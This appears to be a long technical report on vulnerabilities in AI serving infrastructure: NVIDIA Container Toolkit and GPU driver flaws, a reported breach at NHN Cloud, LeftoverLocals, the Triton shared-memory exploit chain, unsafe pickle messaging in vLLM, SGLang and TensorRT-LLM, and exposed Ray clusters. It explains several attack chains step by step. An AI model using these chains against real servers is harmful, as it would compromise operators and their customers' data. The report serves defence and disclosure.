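Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released version 1.16.2 on 26 September. NVIDIA's security team then realised that the patch was incomplete, and Trend Micro reported the same problem. The bypass received its own identifier, CVE-2025-23359, in early 2025. Wiz withheld the technical details until version 1.17.4 had fixed it. Before version 1.17.4, operators who had installed the first patch were still vulnerable.

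The second, more drastic fix stopped the toolkit from attaching the compatibility libraries to the container's default library folder, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025). But the July 2025 flaw was in a hook for the same CUDA compatibility feature, so the feature had caused three serious vulnerabilities.

The first two flaws did not affect systems that used the Container Device Interface (CDI), a different method of giving containers access to devices. The third flaw did affect CDI systems, and in toolkit versions before 1.17.5 it affected only them. An operator who had switched to CDI because of the first flaw could have become vulnerable to the third.

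### Why cloud services have the most to lose

On a workstation, an attacker has to persuade someone to run a malicious image, perhaps by publishing it under an attractive name. In a company's own cluster, the attacker needs permission to start containers or access to the company's image registry. A cloud service that runs customers' images lets anyone with an account start containers.

Escaping a container also gives an attacker more on a shared server, because root access to the host lets them read or change the models and data of every other customer on the machine. The host usually holds credentials for the cluster's control system too, which may let the attacker reach other machines. Even if the contract company ran only its own carefully checked images, another customer on the same server could escape and steal its weights. The company could not install the patch itself, because the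 toolkit on the host belongs to the provider.

Wiz tested CVE-2024-0132 on real services and could exploit it at several cloud providers. At some of them, it could take over an entire cluster shared by several customers. Amazon also relied on the toolkit and had to issue updates for its managed container service and for Bottlerocket, its operating system for running containers (Wiz, 2024).

Keeping a GPU server off the public internet does little to prevent these attacks, because the malicious code arrives inside the container image. Wiz therefore advised operators to start by patching the machines that run images from public or untrusted sources.

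### New flaws and a real breach in 2026

The toolkit had another serious flaw in 2026, CVE-2026-24260. Like the 2024 flaw, it is a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54722 · Nvidia · Container Toolkit+1* (2026) dates the flaw's publication to 1 July, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* says version 1.19.1 fixes it. The vulnerability tracker OffSeq had found no reports of exploitation by mid-November.

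| Toolkit flaw | Published | Severity score | Fixed in version | Cause |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | 9.0 | 1.16.2 (incomplete) | File changed between check and use |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | 8.3 | 1.17.4 | Bypass of the previous fix |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | 9.0 | 1.17.8 | Privileged hook inherited the image's settings |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | 8.5 | 1.19.1 | Change between check and use |

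The GPU driver is a larger target. It runs inside the host's kernel, and every container with a GPU must communicate with it. The security company Quarkslab found two bugs in NVIDIA's open-source Linux driver that could let an unprivileged process read and write kernel memory. On 30 September 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 98 vulnerabilities in its GPU driver in a single bulletin. According to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), 63 of them were high severity. Not all of them would help someone inside a container, since the list also includes Windows bugs and bugs that only cause a crash.

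On 6 December 2026, the South Korean provider NHN Cloud disclosed that intruders had broken into the National AI Data Center in Gwangju, which it runs. Faisal (2026) reports in *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* that the site serves about 200 institutions and companies. NHN Cloud said the attackers had used a flaw in NVIDIA's GPU driver to get into a container. It also found malware on some of its hypervisors, the software that runs customers' virtual machines and keeps them apart. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* reports that some customers' virtual servers had communicated with outside addresses, but that NHN Cloud had not confirmed any leak of personal data.

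NHN Cloud recorded the first intrusion attempt on 29 November and was still trying to find out when the attackers got in, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026). NHN Cloud blocked the attackers' addresses and disabled the API of a management tool they had compromised.

NHN Cloud has not explained how the intruders were able to run code on the machine, which an attacker normally has to do before exploiting a driver flaw. Nor has it explained how they got from the container to the hypervisors. If they used the driver flaw to do that, this was a real attack of the kind that Wiz had only demonstrated. If they used stolen credentials or the management tool, the flaw may have played a smaller part.

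NHN Cloud has not named the flaw. It could be one of the September vulnerabilities, but nobody has confirmed this. The day after the company's notice, NVIDIA published another vulnerability, CVE-2026-65152, with a score of 8.8. According to Schock (2026) in *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber*, the Linux driver checks permissions incorrectly, so an ordinary user with access to the GPU can change memory that they share with the host and that should be read-only. The timing suggests that this could be the flaw in NHN Cloud's notice, but it may be a coincidence.

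### Containers, virtual machines and dedicated GPUs

Wiz concludes from its findings that a container should never be the only barrier between customers. It advises designers to assume that the container software has an undiscovered flaw and to add at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. Wiz sells cloud security products, so it has some interest in making the problem sound serious. But four serious vulnerabilities in one component in less than two years are good evidence for its view.

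Containers on the same server share its kernel and GPU driver, so one serious flaw in either can expose every customer. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and if the provider assigns it a whole GPU, it also runs its own copy of the driver and the toolkit. A customer who exploits one of the toolkit flaws then becomes root only inside the virtual machine they already rent. To reach other customers, they need a second flaw, in the hypervisor or the hardware.

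Google's gVisor is a compromise between the two. It handles many of a container's requests itself instead of passing them to the host's kernel, so an attacker has fewer ways to exploit that kernel. But Wiz found that CVE-2024-0132 could bring the host's files into a gVisor container, because the toolkit attaches them from outside the container. The final step, taking over the host through Docker, needed adjustments on some versions of Linux.

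Virtual machines cost more to run than containers. Each needs memory for its own operating system and usually takes longer to start, which is inconvenient for a service that adds and removes capacity as demand changes. The GPU is the larger expense, because a customer who needs a tenth of a card may have to pay for all of it, and the provider can't sell the idle part to anyone else.

NVIDIA's vGPU software reduces this waste by dividing one card among several virtual machines, but it puts a shared NVIDIA component back on the host. eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* describes one flaw in that component, CVE-2025-33220, through which a malicious virtual machine could compromise the hypervisor. The September 2026 bulletin also included a critical vulnerability in the vGPU software. Virtual machines that share a GPU this way are still better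 separated than containers, but not as well separated as virtual machines that each have a whole GPU.

A dedicated GPU prevents Rowhammer attacks between tenants by keeping other customers off the card's memory. But if the customers' containers share a host, someone who escapes from one can still reach the other customers' files and GPUs. Renting an entire physical server avoids sharing the host, but it is the most expensive choice, particularly for a small company that can't keep all the server's GPUs busy.

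The extra barrier of a virtual machine is less valuable to an organisation that runs only its own images on its own servers. Its main risk is a malicious image that someone downloads or slips into its image store, so it gains more from controlling where images come from and updating the toolkit quickly. A provider that accepts images from the public has a much stronger reason to use virtual machines.

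### LeftoverLocals: reading data without leaving the container

Wiz's researchers first wanted to know whether customers who share a GPU could read each other's models and prompts through the GPU itself. They set this question aside when they saw how many openings the toolkit offered. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits showed that this kind of leak was possible on several manufacturers' GPUs, through a flaw they called LeftoverLocals.

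Local memory is a small, fast area inside the GPU where a program keeps data it is working on. The affected GPUs did not clear it between programs. An attacker's program could read local memory without first writing to it and collect whatever the previous program had left there. The attacker had to run code on the same GPU as the victim, but did not need root access or a container escape.

Sorensen and Khlaaf tried this on a language model with seven billion parameters running on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. About 5.5 MB leaked each time the GPU ran one of the model's routines, or about 181 MB per query. The leaked data included numbers from just before the model's final step. If the model's weights were public, the attacker could repeat that step and reconstruct, with few errors, the answer the victim was receiving.

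The flaw affected GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination Technologies. The researchers did not find it on NVIDIA, Intel or Arm GPUs, so an attack using it would not have worked on the NVIDIA servers that use the Container Toolkit. Many of the affected chips were in phones and laptops, where an attack would more likely come from a malicious app than from another cloud customer.

Apple fixed the flaw in its A17 and M3 chips and on some older devices, but the M2 MacBook Air the researchers tested was still vulnerable when they published. Qualcomm released new firmware for some devices, and Imagination fixed its driver software in December 2023. AMD planned an optional mode that would clear local memory between programs and stop them from running on the GPU at the same time, which can reduce performance. Developers could also protect their own software by overwriting local memory at the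 end of each GPU routine, but they had to find every routine that used it and make sure the compiler did not remove the overwrite as unnecessary.

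## NVIDIA Triton: taking over a model server through its public API

An attack on an inference server can start with a network request, unlike the attacks on GPU memory and containers, which require someone who can already run code on the machine. In August 2025, Wiz published a chain of flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server that could let anyone who could reach its API take over the server without logging in. NVIDIA has since renamed the product Dynamo-Triton, but security notices still use the old name.

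### Two processes and the memory between them

Triton can serve models from many machine-learning libraries by handing each model to a backend, a component that runs models from one library. Wiz studied the Python backend because it is one of the most popular and several other backends use it internally. An operator may therefore be running it without having chosen it for any model.

The Python backend consists of a C++ part that handles incoming requests and a separate process, the "stub", that loads the model and runs its Python code. Separate processes normally can't access each other's memory, and copying large inputs between them would be slow, so the two parts use shared memory, a region both can read and write. This region also holds the control information they use to coordinate, such as the sizes and locations of data and a queue of internal messages.

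A process finds the region by its name, which ends in a long random identifier that an outsider could not guess. The region's safety therefore depended on keeping the name private.

Triton also lets clients, the programs that send it requests, share memory with it. NVIDIA's *Shared-Memory Extension* describes how a client registers a memory region by giving its key, which is its name in the operating system. A client on the same machine can then write its input to that region and read the output from it, which avoids sending large amounts of data over the network. But registration requests go through the public API, so a client on another machine can send one too.

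### From an error message to control of the server

The attacker first sends a request too large for the Python backend's shared memory. The backend tries to enlarge its memory pool, fails, and returns an error message containing the full name of its internal shared memory region, a leak tracked as CVE-2025-23320.

The attacker cannot open the region directly because it exists only on the server's machine, but can get Triton to open it by sending a valid registration request with the leaked name as the key. Triton did not check whether a region belonged to a client or to its own backend, so it accepted the request. The attacker can then send valid inference requests that make Triton read input from the backend's private memory or write output there.

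In a description of one of the fixes, yinggeh (2025), a contributor to Triton's code, writes that an attacker could overwrite the field that records the size of a block of data with a very large number, then send a request to an "identity" model, which returns its input unchanged. Triton would read far past the end of the block and send everything back as the model's answer. GPUBreach exploited a similar mistake in NVIDIA's GPU driver, which also relied on a length that the attacker could change.

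Yinggeh's example of the leaked data is the C library, a collection of basic functions that most Linux programs load. Anyone can download that code, but the operating system loads it at a random, secret address so that an attacker who corrupts a program doesn't know which address to make it jump to. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz of the security company FuzzingLabs used a different Triton bug to learn this address, as they explain in *Breaking AI Inference Systems* (2025). An attacker could probably also learn it through the shared-memory flaw.

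Wiz outlines two ways to get from there to running code, but has not published the details. Some of the structures in the shared region contain pointers, addresses of other places in memory. The attacker can change a pointer to make the backend read or write outside the region. The attacker can also put forged messages in the queue for the backend to process. NVIDIA gave the chain two more identifiers, CVE-2025-23319 for an out-of-bounds write and CVE-2025-23334 for an out-of-bounds read.

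### Why the separate scores understate the danger

None of the three flaws has a critical severity score (9.0 or higher). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the write flaw 8.1. INCIBE gives the leak 7.5, and BeyondMachines lists the read flaw at 5.9, a medium score. A company that judged the flaws by these scores alone would not have treated any of them as an emergency. The release that fixed them also fixed two flaws rated critical, so a company that installed it quickly also blocked the attack that chains the three flaws.

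The scoring system rates each flaw separately. A flaw that only lets an attacker read memory gets no points for changing data or stopping the server, even if what the attacker reads makes the next step possible. The score also drops if an attack depends on something the attacker can't easily arrange. CVE-2025-23318, a closely related write flaw, also scores 8.1. It is rated as an attack that needs no login and could give full control of the data, but is highly complex. With low complexity, it would score 9.8. Part of that complexity is probably that the attacker doesn't know the name of the memory region, which the leak reveals.

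The published descriptions would not have helped a company see how the flaws connect. They mention that a very large request can disclose information and that reads and writes can go beyond the intended memory. They omit that the public API accepted the name of a private memory region, which is the step that links the flaws.

### Other teams found the same weaknesses

Wiz did not demonstrate a working takeover in its report, but another team had already done so publicly at Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2025, the contest where Wiz broke out of the Container Toolkit. Childs (2025), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*, reports that Wiz could not get its Triton exploit to work in the time allowed on 15 May. Wiz reported its chain to NVIDIA the same day. On 16 May, Ho Xuan Ninh and Tri Dang of Qrious Secure exploited Triton with a chain of four bugs and won $30,000. Childs calls this the first full win against Triton.

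The Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest, later published three advisories crediting the same two researchers. Its *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server SharedMemoryManager Error Message Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) describes an error message that reveals sensitive information. The vulnerability database Vulners lists this flaw as CVE-2025-23320, so it is the same leak that Wiz found.

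The other two advisories describe flaws much like Wiz's, but with different identifiers. CVE-2025-23318 is the write flaw mentioned above, which an attacker triggers with a malformed internal message. CVE-2025-23333 lets an attacker read past the end of a data structure in shared memory. According to the Zero Day Initiative, an attacker could combine either flaw with others to run code as root. The advisories don't list the contest's four bugs, but all three advisories carry the contest's name, so they probably cover three of the four.

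Of the seven attempts on Triton at the contest, two failed and four succeeded with bugs NVIDIA already knew about but had not patched. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz explain that NVIDIA had four engineers audit Triton and the Container Toolkit before the contest, and that the engineers found more than 20 bugs.

FuzzingLabs had one of the four duplicates, and its attack was far simpler than Wiz's. When asked to load a Python model, Triton inserted the model's name into an operating system command without checking it, so an attacker could add their own command by putting it in the name. This gave the attacker reliable control of the server without leaking memory addresses or corrupting memory. NVIDIA knew about the flaw before the contest and published it four months after, in September 2025, as CVE-2025-23316, with a severity score of 9.8.

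### A critical score for what was only shown to be a crash

Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* describes two more flaws, CVE-2025-23310 and CVE-2025-23311. The author found them in their first month at the company, while practising with Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for risky patterns. At least one had been in Triton for more than five years.

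The networking library that Triton uses stores each incoming request in memory as one or more segments. Triton reserved 16 bytes for each segment on the stack, a limited area where a program keeps temporary data. An ordinary request usually has only one segment, so the author first thought the problem was theoretical.

HTTP, the protocol that carries the requests, also lets a client send data in any number of chunks without stating the total length in advance. The author sent a huge number of tiny chunks, which made the library split the request into a huge number of segments. Each chunk took six bytes to send but used 16 bytes of stack. A request of about 3 MB therefore needed about 8 MB of stack, the usual limit on Linux, and the server crashed.

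An ordinary inference request could trigger the crash on a server with default settings. Triton requires no login for most requests unless the operator turns on authentication. An attacker could repeat the request each time the server restarted, keeping it offline with almost no effort.

The researcher then tried to turn the crash into remote code execution, writing a program to test different arrangements of chunks and record the server's state after each crash. This gave them some control over memory, but they found no way to run code. Trail of Bits still calls remote code execution "a realistic outcome" and cites Wiz's work, which is weak support because Wiz's chain used different flaws in a different part of Triton. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) also says that such flaws might lead to remote code execution, but this is standard wording for memory corruption and does not mean that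 anyone has done it.

Both flaws scored 9.8, well above any flaw in Wiz's chain. Going by what researchers have shown, the chain was more dangerous.

NVIDIA's fix moved the data to the heap, a much larger area of memory, and made Triton return an error if it could not get enough space.

### What the attacker gains

As on any inference server, an attacker who can run code on Triton can steal the weights and read or alter requests and answers. Even without running code, the attacker may be able to read or alter requests and answers for Python models, because these pass through the shared memory region that the attacker can already read and write.

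An attacker who takes over the server also gains a foothold in the company's network. The server may hold credentials for the company's model storage, and internal systems may accept connections from it that they would refuse from outside.

Triton often runs in a container, where having root does not mean having root on the host. The Container Toolkit flaws would not help this attacker escape, because they require the container to start from a malicious image. However, the attacker can now run programs on the GPU, and so could try to exploit flaws in the GPU driver, or use Rowhammer if the card is vulnerable.

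### The fix, and what a gateway can block

NVIDIA fixed the flaws in Wiz's chain and both Trail of Bits flaws in release 25.07 on 4 August 2025, 81 days after Wiz's report. The August bulletin covered 17 vulnerabilities. According to BeyondMachines, earlier releases had fixed eight of them, but every flaw in Wiz's chain remained open until 25.07. Wiz advises operators to update both the main server and the Python backend.

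Yinggeh wrote that a companion change to the main server made the shared-memory attack impossible. But in September 2025, NVIDIA disclosed another shared-memory flaw. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23329* (2025), an attacker could find and access the Python backend's shared region and corrupt memory in versions before 25.08. The record lists only a crash as a possible result and does not explain how the attacker would find the region. The August fix may have been incomplete, or there may have been a second way to reach the region.

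NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* advises operators to put a gateway in front of Triton, so that only trusted, validated requests reach it. A gateway that forwards only inference requests would stop Wiz's chain at the second step, because the attacker couldn't register the leaked shared-memory region. Outside customers don't need to register regions, since shared memory is useful only to programs on the same machine. The gateway would also block the model-loading request that FuzzingLabs used. The crash that Trail of Bits found is harder to block because it uses an inference request, but a gateway that limits the number of chunks or reassembles them before forwarding would probably prevent it.

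Triton can also require separate credentials for inference and for administrative tasks such as loading models. NVIDIA's *Inference Protocols and APIs* still describes this option as a beta feature.

### New flaws in 2026, and no known victims

Researchers kept finding ways to crash Triton. In February 2026, Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server EVBufferToJson Uncaught Exception Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) described one that needed no login. According to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026), NVIDIA disclosed three more denial-of-service flaws in March, and release 26.01 fixes them.

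The eight flaws that NVIDIA disclosed in May 2026 were more serious, because two of them let an attacker bypass authentication. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24206* (2026) gives one a severity score of 7.3, and Action1's *CVE-2026-24206* lists the other, CVE-2026-24207, at 9.8. Operators who turned on Triton's access controls in response to the 2025 flaws may have had less protection than they thought, though the public descriptions don't specify which controls an attacker could bypass. Release 26.03 fixed both flaws.

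The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026), published in September, lists further vulnerabilities in versions up to 26.06, including that release.

No public report describes anyone using these flaws against a real victim. CISA recorded no exploitation of CVE-2025-23329 or CVE-2026-24206, but it made both assessments within a day of publication, so they could not cover later attacks. heise online's *AI Tools* also found no signs of attacks when it reported on a group of Triton flaws in 2026, but added that administrators had no clear way to recognise a server that had already been attacked.

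Wiz's chain would be easy to miss because it uses valid API calls, and a crash can look like an ordinary fault. Operators who ran an exposed server before August 2025 could search their logs for requests to register a shared-memory region with the Python backend's name, which no legitimate client had a reason to send. The search only works if the server or gateway recorded request contents, and many do not.

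## vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM: one unsafe messaging pattern copied between projects

Several other inference servers had a simpler weakness than Triton, where Wiz's attack needed a leaked name to reach the server's private memory. Their processes exchanged pickle messages over network connections without authenticating the sender, so an attacker who could send a message over one of these connections could run code on the machine. In November 2025, the security company Oligo Security reported, under the name ShadowMQ, that it had found this flaw in six projects, including vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. Some of their developers had copied the code from one another.

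### Why a model server sends messages to itself

The largest models do not fit on one GPU. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* gives the example of a model with 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so an operator might spread the model over 16 of them, with about 50 GB of weights on each. Sixteen GPUs usually require at least two machines, which have to exchange data to produce each answer.

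Even on one machine, vLLM divides its work between processes. An API server handles requests from users, an engine decides which requests to run next, and each GPU has its own worker. A server with four GPUs runs six processes, and one with eight GPUs and four copies of the model runs 17.

The main reason is speed. vLLM's developers found that a small model on an H100 can finish a step in about five milliseconds. If the same process also had to read requests and prepare answers, the GPU would spend much of its time waiting.

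Many of the messages between these processes travel through ZeroMQ, a library that connects programs on the same machine or over a network. ZeroMQ delivers plain bytes, so the developer must choose how to convert Python objects to bytes and back. Pickle is the easiest choice because it handles almost any object without needing a description of its structure.

### How a message becomes running code

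The Python version of ZeroMQ, pyzmq, has a function that receives a message and loads it as a pickle without checking where it came from. Loading a pickle can run any function the sender names, so an attacker can take control of the process with one message.

One SGLang component catches errors caused by bad messages, but Orca Security, a cloud security company, points out that the attacker's code has already run by then.

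The API's protection does not help either, because these messages arrive at a separate socket, an endpoint that other programs can connect to, and never pass through the API. The contract company could require a key for every customer request and still leave this socket open without knowing it exists.

### From Llama Stack to six projects

Oligo Security first noticed the pattern in 2024, in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications with its Llama models. According to Oligo's *CVE-2024-50050*, the framework's default inference code used the pyzmq function on a network socket. Operators who used a different inference service, such as Amazon's Bedrock, were not affected. Oligo reported the flaw on 29 September 2024, and 11 days later Meta released a fix that replaced pickle with JSON.

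Meta gave the flaw a severity score of 6.3, while the security company Snyk gave it 9.3. The maintainer of pyzmq agreed that the function was unsafe for messages from untrusted senders, but said Meta had chosen to use it on an open socket. The pyzmq documentation now warns about this.

Oligo then searched other inference servers and found nearly identical code. Its best evidence of copying is in SGLang, where the vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo also found that Modular's Max Server had borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang.

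The evidence of copying is weaker for the other projects. Oligo does not identify a file that TensorRT-LLM's developers copied, and the flaw was found first in Llama Stack but did not necessarily originate there. The Hacker News (2025) nevertheless calls the Llama Stack flaw the root cause. Some developers probably made the same mistake independently, since pyzmq had offered the function for about eight years without a clear warning.

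| Project | Identifier | Fix | State in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | JSON instead of pickle | Fixed in version 0.0.41 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | New engine without the flaw | Old engine never repaired |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | Authentication code on each message | Fixed in version 0.18.2 |
| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | msgpack, a format for plain data | Fixed |
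| SGLang | None given by Oligo | Partial changes | Incomplete |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None given by Oligo | None | Still vulnerable |

vLLM's developers wrote that they had "decided not to fix this issue", although Oligo counts vLLM as fixed. According to their advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-9PCC-GVX5-R5WM* (2025), a fix would have required extensive changes to an old engine that had been off by default since version 0.8.0. Operators who turned the old engine back on stayed vulnerable. The entry lists version 0.10.0 as the first without the flaw.

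The vLLM flaw was also harder to exploit than the one in Llama Stack. It existed only when an operator split a model across several machines in a particular way. The secondary machines connected to the primary one and loaded whatever it sent them, so an attacker had to control the primary machine or redirect traffic on the local network. An intruder could use the flaw to spread from one machine to the rest of the group, but would rarely gain initial access through it.

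NVIDIA's fix for TensorRT-LLM attaches a code to each message, computed from the message and a secret key. The receiver rejects a message if the code is wrong. This blocks outsiders' messages as long as the key stays secret, but it does not make pickle any safer. In May 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33255* (2026) described another flaw in how TensorRT-LLM versions before 1.2 load messages, in a different communication component.

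### Does a private network solve the problem?

vLLM's developers leave network isolation to the operator, and there is a reasonable argument for doing so. Checking every message takes time, and PyTorch's developers left authorisation out of its distributed features for performance reasons. A firewall that lets outsiders reach only the API's port would block them from all the sockets described here.

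Many operators do not have such a firewall. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers. We can't tell from this how many AI servers are vulnerable, because ZeroMQ has many other uses and Oligo did not report how many of the sockets loaded pickle messages.

More seriously, operators could follow the instructions and still be exposed. A server often has several network interfaces, some private and some public, and a program can accept connections on one or all of them. One vLLM feature, which passes the model's working data between machines, let the operator specify a private address. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, explains that PyTorch ignored this address when listening and accepted connections on every interface. The flaw scored 9.8 because the feature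 loaded incoming messages as pickles. PyTorch's developers said the behaviour was intentional, so vLLM's developers worked around it in version 0.8.5.

SGLang had the same problem. In February 2026, Igor Stepansky of Orca found a socket in SGLang's image and video generation component that loaded pickle messages from anyone (CVE-2026-3059). The code ignored the setting for the socket's address and listened on all interfaces. Another component, maintained by different developers, had a similar flaw (CVE-2026-3060). Servers that only handle text do not run either component by default.

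The security company Antiproof found a third vulnerable socket (CVE-2026-7301). This one did listen on the address the operator set, which by default accepted connections only from the same machine. But every serving example in SGLang's official installation guide sets the server to listen on all interfaces, which opens both the API and the socket to anyone who can reach the server. The official configuration for Docker Compose, a tool for running containers, also lets the container use the host's network directly, so the container does not hide the extra port.

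These cases weaken the argument that network isolation is the operator's job. Isolation works, but operators had to enforce it with a separate firewall because the software's own settings were unreliable. It also doesn't stop an intruder who is already inside the network, perhaps after taking over another server or escaping from a container.

### Incomplete repairs in SGLang

SGLang's developers added the code behind CVE-2026-3059 on 5 November 2025, the same month Oligo published its report. Orca counted more than 20 places in SGLang that loaded pickle data, so fixing one socket at a time was likely to leave others open.

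Changing the message format can also leave the flaw in place if the software still accepts the old format. A researcher at CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, drafted a patch that tried to read each message as msgpack and, if that failed, as pickle, so that older components would keep working. An attacker could still send a pickle, which would fail to load as msgpack and then be loaded as pickle, running the attacker's code. The draft was acceptable as a temporary measure because it also limited the socket to connections from the same machine. SGLang 0.5.10 later fixed both flaws that Orca reported.

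On 16 July 2026, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another open socket, CVE-2026-14890, in a backup feature. SGLang's developers had begun moving their internal messages to msgpack, but pickle was still the default.

Two weeks later, CERT/CC published six more SGLang flaws. One let an attacker bypass SGLang's restricted pickle loader by using a dangerous function that was not on the loader's list of forbidden functions. PyTorch's restricted loader avoids this problem by listing the permitted functions instead.

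When CERT/CC published its two July notices, none of the flaws in them had a patch. CERT/CC advised operators to turn off pickle messages in SGLang's settings and to block access to the server from untrusted networks. Orca had seen no attacks using its findings when it published them in March, but it considered the flaws very easy to exploit.

### A video that runs code in vLLM

Network isolation cannot block an attack that arrives as an ordinary request. In February 2026, vLLM's developers disclosed CVE-2026-22778, which let an attacker combine two flaws to run code on a server by sending a model a video to process. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) gives it a severity score of 9.8.

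1. The attacker sends an invalid image. The image library produces an error message that contains a memory address, and vLLM sends the message back. As with Triton, a leaked address helps the attacker get around the random placement of code in memory. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, it cuts the number of possibilities from four billion to about eight.
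2. The attacker sends the address of a malicious video, which vLLM downloads and decodes. The decoder writes part of each frame into a space that is too small for it, overwriting the memory next to it.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) explains the second flaw. The video's frames use the JPEG 2000 format, which can store brightness at full resolution and colour at half the width and height. The colour data then takes up a quarter of the space. The malicious file mislabels the two, so that the decoder writes the brightness data into the space for colour. In a frame of W by H pixels, with one byte per pixel, the excess is:

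W × H − (W/2 × H/2) = 0.75 × W × H

A frame of 150 by 64 pixels therefore overwrites 7,200 bytes of other data. The attacker can choose those bytes to replace the address of a function the program will call later, making the program run a command instead.

The attack works only if the server runs a model that accepts video. It affects vLLM from version 0.8.3 until 0.14.1, which fixed it. vLLM's API key does not protect one of the addresses that accepted videos. A gateway could block that address, but any customer with a valid key could still send the video through the normal chat API. OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) reports that attackers could also bypass the key check itself in every version from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0.

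Operators can limit which websites vLLM downloads media from, which makes the attack harder unless the attacker can upload a file to an approved site.

### What a dependency list leaves out

The decoder came from FFmpeg rather than vLLM's own code. vLLM uses OpenCV, a library for images and video that includes its own copy of FFmpeg. A list of the server's Python packages would include OpenCV but might not show FFmpeg, and updating the machine's installed copy of FFmpeg would not replace the bundled one.

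Copied source code is even harder to track. Security scanners usually compare a project's declared dependencies with a database of known vulnerabilities. A scanner can find vLLM's CVEs in a project that installs vLLM as a package, but not in one that only copies a file from it, because copying a file doesn't add vLLM to the declared dependencies. A CVE for vLLM therefore produces no warning for SGLang, even though both may contain the same unsafe code.

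Fixing the original code does not fix the copies, either. When vLLM's developers moved to a new engine, nothing changed in the projects that had borrowed from the old one. Somebody had to find the flaw in each project, report it and persuade the developers to fix it, and the developers chose different solutions. Oligo's criticism of dependency scanning is sound, although the company has a commercial reason to stress what scanners miss. It sells a product that watches for this kind of attack while software is running.

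Searching the code itself works better. Oligo searched across projects for the same function call, and Dong and colleagues similarly found a flaw in ms-swift after seeing the same one in LLaMA-Factory. Comments such as "Adapted from vLLM" help identify copied code, and a team that keeps a record of copied files can check those files whenever the original project publishes a security fix.

Developers can also repeat a mistake without copying any code. Some model files contain a chat template, a short script that arranges a conversation in the form the model expects. In April 2026, CERT/CC reported that one SGLang feature ran these templates without restrictions, so a malicious model file could execute Python code on the server (CVE-2026-5760). Researchers had found the same type of flaw in the llama_cpp_python package in 2024 and in vLLM in late 2025 (The Hacker News, 2026). CERT/CC recommended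 using an existing restricted version of the template software. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists SGLang versions before 0.5.11 as affected.

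## Ray: clusters left open to the internet

Ray is open-source software that spreads AI work over many machines. It is designed to run whatever code people send it, unlike vLLM and SGLang, whose developers never meant their internal messages to run a stranger's code. Until November 2025, Ray had no login of its own. Since at least late 2023, criminals have been taking over Ray clusters that operators left open to the internet, often to mine cryptocurrency.

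### How Ray runs a job

Preparing data, training a model and serving it can each need more computing power than one machine has. Ray lets a developer write one program and run it on a cluster, a group of machines that share the work. Ray began at the University of California, Berkeley, and its main developer is the company Anyscale. According to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray*, Ray has more than 237 million downloads and can run on one machine or up to thousands.

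One machine in the cluster, the head node, coordinates the others. It provides a dashboard, a web page that shows what the cluster is doing, and an API through which developers submit jobs. A job is essentially a command for Ray to run. At the contract company, it might start the script that trains the summarising model. Ray can't distinguish that script from a malicious one, so anyone who can submit a job can run code of their choice. If the cluster has no login, anyone who can reach the dashboard's network address can do this.

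### A vulnerability or intended behaviour?

Security researchers called the missing login a critical vulnerability, and it received the identifier CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale disputed this. *ShadowRay 2.0*, Oligo Security's report on the later attacks, quotes the developers' position that Ray belongs only in a "strictly-controlled network environment" (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025).

Anyscale and the researchers agree about what Ray does but disagree about who is responsible for keeping strangers out. Anyscale argues that running submitted code is Ray's whole purpose, and that operators can use a firewall to control who submits it. The researchers reply that many operators don't follow this advice, and that attackers have exploited the exposed clusters for years.

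The researchers have the better case, because a login checks who users are without stopping Ray from running their code. Anyscale's own hosted service already had a login, and when the company finally added one to the open-source version, Ray kept working as before.

The dispute also made the problem harder for operators to notice. Security scanners usually alert operators to install a fixed version of vulnerable software, but CVE-2023-48022 had no fixed version, so a fully updated cluster was as open as an old one. Lumelsky and Elbaz say that code and configuration scanners would not detect these attacks because Ray's developers had marked the issue as disputed. Anyscale offers a tool that checks whether outsiders can reach a cluster, but operators have to know about it and run it.

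Another Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, showed that relying on a trusted network may not protect Ray even on a single laptop. Developers often run Ray on their own computers, where it accepts connections only from the same machine, but scripts on a web page open in the browser can connect from that machine too. Ray checked the User-Agent header, which identifies the program making a request, to block browsers, but Firefox and Safari let a page's script change that header.

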